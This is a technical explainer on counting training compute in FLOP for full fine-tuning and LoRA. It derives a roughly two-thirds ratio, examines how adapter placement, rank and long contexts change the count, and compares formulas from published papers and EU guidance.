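# Counting training compute for full fine-tuning and for LoRA

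## What is being counted, and what LoRA changes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It became a standard measure of a model's scale after Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow together. The measure also applies to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model (the base model). Full fine-tuning can change every number in the base model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps those numbers fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA sharply cuts the memory that fine-tuning requires, but it removes only about a third of the arithmetic.

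The count matters legally because some laws set thresholds in training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 operations as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and the EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 carry systemic risk. Since August 2025, when the Act's duties for such models began to apply, the Commission has also compared the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as one third of the original model's compute.

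### FLOP and FLOP/s

Neural networks calculate with floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single multiplication or addition of two such numbers. Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying an input by a stored number and adding the product to a running sum, which counts as two FLOP. Modern chips do both steps in one instruction, the fused multiply-add, so some counting software records one operation where other software records two, and counts of the same job can differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, counts two because chip makers usually do so in their own speed figures.

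FLOP is a total amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a speed. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, which many papers call a petaflop/s-day. The same machine would need a little over three years to reach 10^23 FLOP, and a thousand of them would need about 28 hours.

Press reports mix up total compute and computing speed. In its account of the Commission's guidelines, the news site PYMNTS gave an example model's training compute as 10^24 "floating-point operations per second", but the guidelines give a total of 10^24 FLOP for the whole training run. Taken literally, the PYMNTS figure is the combined speed of a billion machines running at 10^15 FLOP/s each, with no indication of how long they run.

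### The three jobs in a training step

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mainly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each token passes through the layers as a list of numbers, called its activations, and each matrix turns one list into another.

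A matrix W with n inputs and m outputs contains m × n weights. Applying it to one token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. For example, a matrix with three inputs and two outputs has six weights and takes 12 FLOP per token. This is why the compute of a whole training run is roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens times a constant. The estimate is rough because looking up a token's embedding (the list of numbers it starts with) involves weights but no arithmetic, and the attention mechanism, which combines information across tokens, does some arithmetic that involves no weights.

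Training repeats one step many thousands of times, and at every matrix that step contains three jobs:

- **Forward pass.** The model runs on a batch of text and predicts each next token. A formula then scores how far the predictions missed. This score is the loss.
- **Activation gradient.** The training software works out how the loss would change if the numbers entering the matrix had been slightly different. To do so it takes the error signal that arrives from the layer above, multiplies it by W once more (with rows and columns swapped), and passes the result to the layer below.
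- **Weight gradient.** The software works out how the loss would change if each weight in W had been slightly different. For this it combines the error signal with the input that the matrix received during the forward pass.

The backward pass consists of computing the activation gradient and the weight gradient. A routine called the optimiser then uses the weight gradients to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

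The software uses only the weight gradient to update W. It needs the activation gradient to update the layers below. A lower layer's output affects the loss only through the layers above it, so the software must trace the error back through all of them to compute how to adjust the lower layer.

Each job involves every weight of the matrix once per token, so the three take about the same amount of compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, relies on this when it triples the forward-pass compute to get the total for training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same proportions to reach 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the estimate now known as the 6ND rule. The optimiser adds very little compute because it runs only once per batch of tokens.

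### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning runs all three jobs at every matrix, as the original training did. It starts from the base model's weights and updates all of them, so each new task produces another model of the original size. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that means storing another 350 GB per task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) set out to avoid this. They suspected that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has a structure simple enough to express with far fewer numbers.

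Their method freezes W and places two thin matrices beside it. Matrix A has r rows and n columns, and matrix B has m rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 4 or 16. An input x goes through W as before. It also goes through A, which compresses it to r numbers, and then through B, which expands those to m numbers. The layer adds the two results:

output = Wx + BAx

In practice, a constant factor scales the second term. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W, which gives a model no larger or slower than the original. Alternatively, the developer can keep the adapter as a small separate file and swap it for others for different tasks.

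Each query or value matrix in GPT-3's attention layers, treated as a single block, is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights. At rank 4, A and B have 49,152 weights each, so the adapter trains 98,304 weights instead of 151 million, or 0.065% as many. Hu and colleagues trained only adapters on these matrices, which reduced the trainable share of the whole model to about 0.01%.

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each and converted them back to 16 bits for each multiplication. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on one GPU, but it did not reduce the number of multiplications.

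The trainable share can also be much larger than in the GPT-3 example. Dettmers and colleagues had to put adapters on every linear layer to match full fine-tuning on large models, because adapters on the query and value matrices alone were not enough. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab also got better results from adapters on all layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the company's *LoRA Without Regret* lists about 3 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256, which is nearly 9% of the base.

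### Why memory falls and most of the arithmetic stays

During training, a GPU's memory holds the weights, their gradients, the activations from the forward pass, and the optimiser state, meaning the running records that the optimiser keeps for each weight it trains. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two records per weight. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB, and Adam's records take up another 56 GB. Gradients, and in some set-ups a second, more precise copy of the weights, can add tens of gigabytes more.

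A frozen weight needs no weight gradient or optimiser records, and LoRA freezes nearly all the weights. The table shows the effect for the GPT-3 matrix above. Its memory figures use the byte counts in *LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which assumes 16-bit numbers throughout. Raschka's example uses 32-bit optimiser records, which would double the optimiser row. The last row uses Thinking Machines Lab's count of operations.

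| One matrix, 12,288 × 12,288 | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights | 151 million | 98,304 | 0.065% |
| Memory for all weights | 302 MB | 302 MB | 100% |
| Memory for weight gradients | 302 MB | 0.2 MB | 0.065% |
| Memory for optimiser state | 604 MB | 0.4 MB | 0.065% |
| Multiply-and-adds per token | 453 million | 302 million | 66.7% |

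With LoRA, the three memory rows together fall to a quarter of their total for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues observed a similar drop for the whole of GPT-3, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The model's 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at two bytes each, so LoRA had removed almost all the memory it could.

The table omits activations because LoRA does not shrink them. The gradient of A depends on the layer's input, so the GPU must keep that input, along with r further numbers per token. Error signals also take up memory. When Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradients of the layer inputs filled 567 MB and the adapter weights only 26 MB. A common remedy is activation recomputation, which discards intermediate results and repeats parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. It reduced the 567 MB to about 18 MB per sequence. Recomputation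 saves memory by adding arithmetic, which is one reason memory is a poor guide to compute.

The last row of the table changes so little because LoRA still requires two of the three jobs. The data must pass up through every frozen matrix to produce a prediction, and the error signal must pass back down through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in the lower layers. Freezing W removes only the computation of its weight gradient, and the adapter adds a little work of its own. Thinking Machines Lab puts the total at slightly more than two thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning, excluding the attention arithmetic that involves no weights, which can be considerable for long texts. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a page of software documentation, gives a figure of about 67%, but this comes from the same analysis and is not independent confirmation. The ratio also assumes adapters from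 the bottom layer to the top. If a developer attaches them only to the top few layers, the error signal can stop there, and the saving is larger.

Training 0.1% of the weights with LoRA takes far more than 0.1% of the compute of full fine-tuning, but many people believe the two shares are equal. The mistake is understandable, because descriptions of LoRA begin with the trainable share, and gradient memory and optimiser memory do shrink in proportion to it. Hu and colleagues also explain LoRA's efficiency partly by the fact that "we do not need to calculate the gradients" for most parameters. That is true of weight gradients, but the backward pass also computes activation gradients, and a reader who does not know about them may conclude that the backward pass almost disappears. Even then, the forward pass would take a third of the full compute, so a figure of 0.1% requires assuming that the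 frozen layers do no computation at all. For the GPT-3 adapters, whose trainable share is 0.01%, scaling the compute by that share gives a figure about 6,700 times too low.

Measured speeds also show a saving from LoRA, though a smaller one than the compute count predicts. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 32.5 tokens per second per GPU with full fine-tuning and 43.1 with LoRA. Each token took about a quarter less time, even though LoRA trained 10,000 times fewer parameters. If training time depended only on arithmetic, cutting the arithmetic by a third would have raised throughput by half, to nearly 49 tokens per second. Time also depends on how fast data moves within and between chips and on how much of the time the chips are busy. Zhang and colleagues found that the LoRA variants they compared with their own tended to use the hardware less efficiently.

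All these ratios are per token. The total compute for a job also depends on how many tokens it processes, and LoRA does not always learn as much from each token as full fine-tuning does. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the two methods learned equally well from small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but LoRA fell behind when a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. A LoRA run that needs 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the same result uses as much compute as full fine-tuning.

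## Deriving the count from the matrix multiplications

The two-thirds figure comes from adding up the compute for a few matrix multiplications. The sum gives a formula for the compute of any fine-tuning job, and its terms show which jobs deviate from two thirds.

### One linear layer

Multiplying a matrix with p rows and q columns by a matrix with q rows and s columns takes 2pqs FLOP, from pqs multiplications and about as many additions. All the counts below use this rule.

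Suppose a layer has an m × n weight matrix W and the batch contains b tokens. The tokens' inputs form the columns of an n × b matrix X. The forward pass computes WX, which takes 2bmn FLOP. In the backward pass, the layer receives an m × b matrix E, which contains an error signal for each output and token. Multiplying the transpose of W by E gives the activation gradient and takes 2bmn FLOP. Multiplying E by the transpose of X gives the weight gradient. The gradient for each of the mn weights is a sum of b products of an input and an error, so this also takes 2bmn FLOP. Full fine-tuning therefore takes 2bmn FLOP in the forward pass and 4bmn in the backward pass.

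LoRA omits the weight gradient of W and adds six smaller products. In the forward pass, AX takes 2brn FLOP and multiplying the result by B takes 2brm. The backward pass computes gradients for A and B and propagates the error signal through both matrices. These four products take 4br(m + n) FLOP.

| Step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, through W | 2bmn | 2bmn |
| Forward, through A and B | none | 2br(m + n) |
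| Activation gradient, through W | 2bmn | 2bmn |
| Weight gradient of W | 2bmn | none |
| Backward, for A and B | none | 4br(m + n) |
| Total | 6bmn | 4bmn + 6br(m + n) |

For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 and an adapter of rank 8, full fine-tuning takes 56.6 million FLOP per token and LoRA takes 38.0 million, of which the adapter accounts for 0.3 million.

Thinking Machines Lab derived its ratio the same way, for one token and an N × N matrix. The lab counted 3N² multiply-adds for full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6NR for LoRA at rank R. At 2 FLOP per multiply-add, these counts match the totals in the table for m = n = N.

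*Run LoRA Run* (Cherniuk, Mikhalev and Oseledets, 2023) counts the operations in the same layer to speed up LoRA by choosing the order of multiplications that takes the least compute. Its count for the usual forward pass matches the table. Its count for the most direct backward pass is higher by 2brn, because the software discards AX after the forward pass to save memory and recomputes it later.

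Their work also shows that the total depends on the order of multiplication. Software can compute the gradients of A and B by first multiplying E by the transpose of X and then multiplying the result by the adapter matrices. This gives the same gradients, but the first product is the weight gradient of W, so the saving disappears. Cherniuk and colleagues considered several such orders and found that they reduce compute, if at all, only at very high ranks. Software can also add BA to W before the forward pass. This takes 2mnr FLOP regardless of the number of tokens in the batch, so for the 3,072 by 3,072 matrix it takes less compute than the usual order once a batch exceeds 1,536 tokens. At low ranks this choice hardly affects the total, because the adapter accounts for so little of the compute.

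### Summing over a transformer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, contains hundreds of such matrices. Kaplan and colleagues added up the FLOP for a transformer of the standard shape. If d is the model's width (how many numbers represent a token between layers), each layer has 4d² weights in its four attention matrices and 8d² in its two feed-forward matrices. The model therefore has N = 12 × layers × d² parameters, and a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that the backward pass takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, which gives a total of 6N per token and 6ND for a run of D tokens. D counts every token processed, including repeats, so for three passes over a dataset, D is three times the number of tokens in the dataset.

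To extend the rule to frozen weights, split the 6 into 4 for the forward pass and activation gradient, which every weight needs, and 2 for the weight gradient, which only trainable weights need. This gives the 4+2 formula:

training compute = (4 × N_total + 2 × N_trainable) × D

N_total includes the adapters, and when every weight is trainable the formula reduces to 6ND. Dividing the LoRA count by the count for full fine-tuning of the base model gives a simple ratio:

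LoRA ÷ full fine-tuning = 2/3 + (adapter weights ÷ base weights)

Neither formula includes the optimiser. Epoch AI's analysis of backward and forward passes estimates that Adam takes about 18 FLOP per trainable weight per update. Since the rest of full fine-tuning takes 6 FLOP per weight for every token in the batch, the optimiser adds 0.07% with a batch of 4,096 tokens, and less with larger batches.

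Authors also differ on which parameters belong in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table because their scaling laws came out cleaner without it. Their 6ND therefore excludes the final multiplication, which turns the last layer's output into a score for every token (a word or word part) in the vocabulary. Most later users of the rule count all the parameters. This counts the embedding table correctly if the model uses the same table to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. If the model has two separate tables, the lookup table adds parameters but no multiplications, so 6ND comes out slightly too high.

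### A reference job

The following sections compare counting methods on one job. The base model is Llama-3.2-3B, an openly available model from Meta with 3.21 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 3,072. The developer trains it on one billion tokens, using either full fine-tuning or rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of every layer.

Each query matrix has 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so its adapter has 8 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 49,152 weights. The value matrices have only 1,024 outputs because several attention heads share each set of values, so their adapters have 32,768 weights each. Over 28 layers, this comes to 2,293,760 trainable parameters, or 0.07% of the base model.

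- **Full fine-tuning:** 6 × 3.21 billion × 1 billion = 1.93 × 10^19 FLOP.
- **LoRA:** (4 × 3.215 billion + 2 × 0.0023 billion) × 1 billion = 1.29 × 10^19 FLOP.

The ratio of LoRA compute to full fine-tuning compute is 0.667. Nearly all of the LoRA total comes from the frozen weights, which take 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP for the forward pass and the same for the activation gradients. The adapters add about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 0.1%. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s would need 5.4 hours for full fine-tuning and 3.6 hours for LoRA.

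Llama-3.2-3B uses the same vocabulary table of 394 million weights for its input embedding and its output projection, so the full parameter count is the right one here. Omitting the table, as Kaplan and colleagues do, would lower the full fine-tuning figure by 12%, to 1.69 × 10^19.

### Where the adapters sit

The 4+2 formula assumes adapters from the bottom layer to the top. If a developer puts them in the upper layers alone, the error signal stops at the lowest adapter, and the frozen layers underneath cost only the forward pass's 2 FLOP per weight and token. A more general version of the formula is:

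training compute = (2 × N_total + 2 × N_reached + 2 × N_trainable) × D

N_reached is the number of parameters from the lowest adapted layer upwards, including the output table. The results for the reference model are:

| Layers with adapters | LoRA compute (FLOP) | Share of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 1.29 × 10^19 | 0.67 |
| Top 14 | 1.00 × 10^19 | 0.52 |
| Top 7 | 0.86 × 10^19 | 0.45 |
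| Top layer only | 0.74 × 10^19 | 0.38 |
| Bottom layer only | 1.29 × 10^19 | 0.67 |

The top and bottom layers hold the same number of adapter weights, but adapting only the bottom layer takes about as much compute as adapting all 28, because the error signal has to pass back through every layer above it. Even for one base model and one dataset, an analyst therefore can't determine the compute from the number of trainable parameters without also knowing where the adapters are.

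The same reasoning applies to a first layer that receives raw data, such as the pixels of an image. Epoch AI points out that this layer needs no activation gradient, since training does not change the data. Its backward pass therefore takes as much compute as its forward pass, while in every other layer the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass. Epoch AI checked this on small test networks with a profiler (software that records the operations a program performs). With large batches, the backward-to-forward ratio approached 1:1 for a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer and 2:1 for one with nearly all its weights in later layers. Epoch AI warned that its profiler overcounts some operations and undercounts others, but the results agree with the derivation.

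In such a first layer, full fine-tuning takes 4bmn FLOP and LoRA slightly more than 2bmn, so LoRA roughly halves the compute. This saving is almost negligible in language models. Full fine-tuning updates the embedding table beneath the first layer, so backpropagation has to continue through that layer to reach the table. LoRA usually leaves the table frozen, so the software can skip the activation gradients for the first layer's query, key and value matrices. For the reference job, this would lower the total by about 0.2%.

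Epoch AI uses a common shortcut, estimating training compute as three times the compute of the forward pass. For LoRA at low rank with adapters in all layers, the correct multiple is two, because the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass.

### High ranks and mixture-of-experts models

The ratio equals two thirds plus the adapter's size relative to the base model, so it rises with the rank. The reference job's adapters are too small to affect it much. Rank-256 adapters on all the linear layers of Llama-3.2-3B would have 389 million weights, 12% of the base model's count, and would raise the ratio to 0.79. For the Llama-3.1-8B model that Thinking Machines Lab tested, rank-256 adapters have 0.70 billion weights, and the ratio is about 0.75.

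With the usual order of multiplications, LoRA takes as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning when the adapters have a third as many weights as the base model. For a square matrix, this break-even rank is one sixth of the width, or 512 for a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix. Above it, LoRA takes more arithmetic than full fine-tuning, even when it trains fewer weights. At the break-even rank LoRA still saves memory, because its gradients and optimiser state take up about a third as much space as in full fine-tuning.

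For mixture-of-experts models, N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. These models divide some of their layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The other experts perform no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, so using the total would overstate the compute roughly tenfold.

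The same applies to the adapters. Thinking Machines Lab trained a separate adapter for each expert and divided the rank by eight, the number of experts that process each token. A file with all the adapters therefore contains many more weights than any one token uses. The ratio stays close to two thirds if the count includes only active parameters for the base model and active adapter weights for LoRA. Using total parameters for full fine-tuning and active parameters for LoRA would give about one fifteenth, but most of that apparent saving would come from the mismatch.

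The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a draft published in April of that year, defined the P in its formula 6 × P × D as the parameters "active per forward pass". In the final guidelines, the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and limits the formula to "some dense large language models", where dense means that every token uses every parameter. The two definitions agree for dense models, but applying the final one to a mixture-of-experts model, which the word "dense" excludes, would give a figure that is too high.

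### Long contexts

The parameter count leaves out the part of attention that involves no weights. In each layer, the model scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the current token's query, then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those scores. The compute for both steps depends on the number of earlier tokens.

For one earlier token, the comparison takes about 2d FLOP and the weighted sum another 2d. In a text of T tokens, each token has on average about T/2 tokens before it, so these two steps take about 2Td FLOP per token per layer in the forward pass. This matches the context term that Kaplan and colleagues include alongside 2N in their forward-pass formula and then drop from 6N. Epoch AI's count for an attention layer is twice as high because it includes comparisons between every token and all T tokens. Language models mask out the later tokens, but some software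 computes the masked scores anyway and discards them, and Epoch AI's figure applies in that case.

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass here too, but for a different reason. Each product has two inputs, both activations, and the error signal has to reach both. The total is 6 × layers × T × d FLOP per token. None of it is a weight gradient, so LoRA saves nothing on this part. Hu, Su and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion from complexity theory in *Computational Limits of Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) Fine-Tuning for Transformer Models*. Computed directly, LoRA's gradients take time that grows with the square of the text's length, as the forward pass does. They also proved, under a widely used conjecture about how hard certain problems are, that faster approximations exist only if the inputs, weights and adapters stay below a certain size.

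Adding the attention term to the reference job gives these figures:

| Tokens per text | Attention term (FLOP) | Full fine-tuning (FLOP) | LoRA (FLOP) | LoRA ÷ full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term ignored | 0 | 1.93 × 10^19 | 1.29 × 10^19 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 0.21 × 10^19 | 2.14 × 10^19 | 1.50 × 10^19 | 0.70 |
| 32,768 | 1.69 × 10^19 | 3.62 × 10^19 | 2.98 × 10^19 | 0.82 |
| 131,072 | 6.76 × 10^19 | 8.69 × 10^19 | 8.05 × 10^19 | 0.93 |

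LoRA saves about 0.64 × 10^19 FLOP in every row, so the saving is a smaller share of the total as the total grows. If the software also computes the masked half of the scores, the ratios for the three text lengths rise to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.96.

T is the length of the training examples, which may be far below the maximum the model accepts. With 500-token examples, the attention term adds 1.3% to the compute for full fine-tuning of the reference model. Developers often pack several short examples into one long sequence. T is still the length of an example if the software keeps each example's attention separate, but it is the length of the whole sequence if tokens can attend across examples.

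Long texts therefore make the two-thirds ratio less accurate and 6ND too low. With texts of 32,768 tokens, full fine-tuning of the reference model takes 1.9 times the compute that 6ND gives, and LoRA takes 2.3 times what the 4+2 formula gives.

### Footnote 13 of the EU guidelines

For a model of the standard shape with width d and context length T, the forward pass takes 24 × layers × d² FLOP per token for the weights and 2 × layers × T × d for attention. The ratio of attention to weights is therefore T ÷ 12d. Kaplan and colleagues called the attention term relatively small when the model's width is greater than one twelfth of the context length. This is generous, because the two terms are equal at exactly one twelfth. Their own models were mostly well above that limit. One of the larger ones had a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, so its attention term was about 5% of its weight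 term.

Footnote 13 of the European Commission's guidelines uses the same fraction to define which dense models are large enough for the formula 6 × P × D. A model qualifies when its parameter count, rather than its width, is "significantly larger than one twelfth" of the context length in tokens, which the Commission says makes the attention term negligible. The April draft included the same test and linked to the paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The fraction, the stated purpose and the link all suggest that the Commission meant the model's width and wrote the number of parameters by mistake.

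One twelfth of a 32,768-token context is 2,731. The reference model's width of 3,072 is only just above that, and the attention term nearly doubles its total compute. Its parameter count of 3.21 billion is more than a million times larger than 2,731, and would equal one twelfth of the context only if the context were 38 billion tokens long. Taken literally, then, the footnote's condition excludes no general-purpose model, and the footnote describes the attention term as negligible in cases where it accounts for nearly half the compute.

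A provider who relies on the footnote could report far too little compute. The European Commission lets providers choose their own method if they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. On the reference model, the omitted attention term passes 30% of the 6ND figure at about 11,200 tokens per text. For LoRA, it passes 30% of the 4+2 figure at about 7,500 tokens, because the total is smaller and the omission is the same. At 32,768 tokens, the omission for full fine-tuning is 88% of the reported figure, although the job easily passes the footnote's test. In its much stricter draft, the Commission presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%, a limit the omission would exceed on the reference model at about 2,000 tokens.

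6ND undercounts compute less for wide models. With a width of 16,384, a model of the standard shape has an attention term of about 17% at 32,768 tokens, which is within the 30% margin. The problem mainly affects smaller models trained on long texts, a common case in fine-tuning. If the original developer trained mostly on short texts and the downstream modifier trains on long ones, 6ND undercounts the modification more than the original training, which makes the modifier's share look too small.

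The guidelines are not binding, and the 30% margin applies regardless of the footnote, so a provider cannot use the mistake to justify an inaccurate estimate. To check whether 6ND is accurate enough, a provider can divide the length of the training texts (T) by twelve times the model's width (d). For full fine-tuning of a dense model, 6ND is accurate enough if the result is well below 0.3. For LoRA, the corresponding limit is 0.2, because the weights take two thirds as much arithmetic. Above these limits, the provider should add 6 × layers × T × d for every token.

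## Formulas in papers and public guidance, applied to one job

Published formulas for LoRA compute differ mainly in how much compute they count for the frozen weights. For the reference job (rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B, one billion tokens), the 4+2 formula gives 1.29 × 10^19 FLOP. Other formulas give totals from 4.6 × 10^15 to 1.93 × 10^19 FLOP, a factor of about 4,200.

Some papers count both the forward pass and the activation gradient. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, count 4 FLOP per token for each base parameter and 6 for each adapter parameter. *Budgeted LoRA* (2026) counts two forward passes through the frozen layer plus three through the adapter. Both are the 4+2 formula in different notation. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's outputs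 to its training data, start with the same terms but leave out the adapter's. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a range of one to two forward passes.

Other formulas include less of the computation. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) count only the forward pass for frozen weights when they compare LoRA with CASAL, their method for training part of one layer so that a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. *DR-LoRA* (2026), a paper on mixture-of-experts models, tabulates only the forward pass in its analysis of training compute. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) counts only the adapters' own computation. Wondrasek (2026) does the same with a smaller multiplier in *Fine-Tuning Foundation Models Under the EU AI Act*, a compliance guide from the consultancy SoftwareSeni.

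In the table, N_base is the number of frozen parameters.

| Formula | Who uses it | Result (FLOP) | Result ÷ derived count | What it leaves out or adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × N_total × D | European Commission's formula, if applied to LoRA | 1.93 × 10^19 | 1.50 | Adds weight gradients for frozen weights |
| (4 × N_base + 6 × N_trainable) × D | Huang and colleagues; *Budgeted LoRA* | 1.29 × 10^19 | 1.00 | Same as the 4+2 formula |
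| 4 × N_base × D | Jiao and colleagues | 1.28 × 10^19 | 0.999 | Leaves out the adapters' own work |
| Between 2 × N_base × D and 4 × N_base × D | *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 0.64 to 1.28 × 10^19 | 0.50 to 0.999 | At the low end, leaves out the activation gradient |
| (2 × N_base + 6 × N_trainable) × D | Yang and colleagues | 6.4 × 10^18 | 0.50 | Leaves out the activation gradient through frozen weights |
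| 2 × N_total × D | *DR-LoRA* | 6.4 × 10^18 | 0.50 | Leaves out the whole backward pass |
| 6 × N_trainable × D | *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* | 1.4 × 10^16 | 0.0011 | Leaves out all work through frozen weights |
| 2 × N_trainable × D | Wondrasek | 4.6 × 10^15 | 0.00036 | Leaves out all work through frozen weights and the adapters' backward pass |

### Formulas that count both passes

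The formula 6 × N_total × D (the European Commission's 6 × P × D) gives a result 50% too high for LoRA because it includes weight gradients for the frozen weights. The result does match the operations performed when LoRA is run with full activation recomputation, a common set-up, because the second forward pass brings the total to 6 FLOP per frozen weight per token. This match is a coincidence, because full fine-tuning with the same recomputation takes 8 FLOP per weight per token.

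The formula that Jiao and colleagues use omits only the adapters' own computation, which is 0.1% of the total for the reference job. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at rank 128, where adapters on every linear layer would account for about 6%. Their running times support the assumption that LoRA's backward pass takes about as much computation as its forward pass. On one GPU, a data-selection method that needs only forward passes took close to 4 hours, and one that also needs LoRA gradients took close to 9. Running time is a rough measure of computation, but the ratio of 2.25 is much closer to the 2 expected if the passes are equal than to the roughly 1 expected if the backward pass involves only the adapters.

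The paper on regularized replay underestimates the compute for full fine-tuning by a third. It counts the backward pass as equal to the forward pass, which gives a total of two forward passes instead of three. Its upper limit for LoRA is also two forward passes, which is nearly exact. A reader who compares the two figures could therefore wrongly conclude that LoRA may save no compute.

*Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) has the right terms for LoRA's backward pass but counts each multiply-add as one operation instead of two. For the reference job, this gives 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP for the backward pass instead of 6.4 × 10^18. Adding that to a forward pass counted at 2 FLOP per weight would give three quarters of the correct total.

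Figures for a much smaller network also fit the derivation. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a network of 675,609 parameters that learns to choose actions by trial and error. LoRA added 0.6% to the forward pass at rank 1 and 7.3% at rank 12, and it cut the backward pass by 43–50%. If the backward pass of full fine-tuning takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, these changes imply a total saving of 26–33%. The paper reports 25–30% per step of experience. This is slightly lower, possibly because the network also runs forward passes to choose its actions, which LoRA does not shorten.

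### Leaving out the activation gradient

In their appendix, Yang and colleagues count the backward pass as twice the forward pass of "the components whose weights are being updated", which for LoRA are the adapters. This leaves out the activation gradient through every frozen matrix, which is half the total compute for the reference job. They describe this step correctly in the main text, where they explain that training layer 16 of a 32-layer model with the usual loss requires carrying gradients from the output back to that layer.

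The error makes CASAL's advantage over LoRA look smaller. The appendix puts LoRA at one third of the compute of full fine-tuning and CASAL at about 1%, which the paper rounds to a 30-fold advantage. With LoRA at two thirds, the advantage is about 67-fold. However, according to a footnote, the CASAL figure covers only the last of the method's three stages. An earlier stage runs each question through the base model to record activations at a chosen layer (layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B). A forward pass through the lower half of that model takes about 17 times as much compute per token as the paper counts for CASAL training. Leaving this stage out makes CASAL's advantage look larger, and the net effect depends on how many passes over the data each method needs.

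Counting only the forward pass for frozen weights would be correct if the only adapter were on the output matrix, because no frozen matrix would lie between the adapter and the loss. If the adapters are in the last layer of the reference model, the error signal must still pass through the output matrix, and the formula gives a count that is 13% too low.

*DR-LoRA* presents its analysis as one of training compute, but its table counts only the forward pass, with 4,398 billion FLOP for the frozen experts and 137 billion for the adapters. LoRA therefore adds 3.1% to the compute of the forward pass. When the backward pass is included, LoRA takes 9,208 billion FLOP and full fine-tuning of the experts takes 13,194 billion, a ratio of 0.70.

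*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) goes further and claims that LoRA increases FLOP in training as well as in use. For a whole training step, this is true only above the break-even rank. LoRA can take longer without using more FLOP. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, derives the same two-thirds ratio but measures longer training steps with LoRA on several small models.

### Counting only the trainable parameters

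The formula 6 × N_trainable × D is the 6ND rule with N counting only trainable parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, defines N as "(trainable) parameters". This definition makes no difference in a model's original training, where every weight is trainable. For LoRA, it leaves out nearly all of the compute, and the result for the reference job is about 935 times too low.

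The federated fine-tuning paper uses its adapter-only count more narrowly, to compare ranks for devices with limited resources. The count is suitable for measuring the work that adapters add, but it is a poor guide to total compute. Halving the rank in the reference job halves the count but lowers total compute by only about 0.05%.

*First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) shows that most of the arithmetic in LoRA training is multiplication by frozen matrices. It compares one such multiplication with the adapter's matching step. For the reference model's query matrix, the frozen multiplication takes 9.4 million multiply-adds per token, while the adapter's step takes 49,152. The paper's system therefore moves the frozen multiplications to the phone's neural processor and can leave the rest of training on the CPU. This move would save almost nothing if the adapter-only count were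 right.

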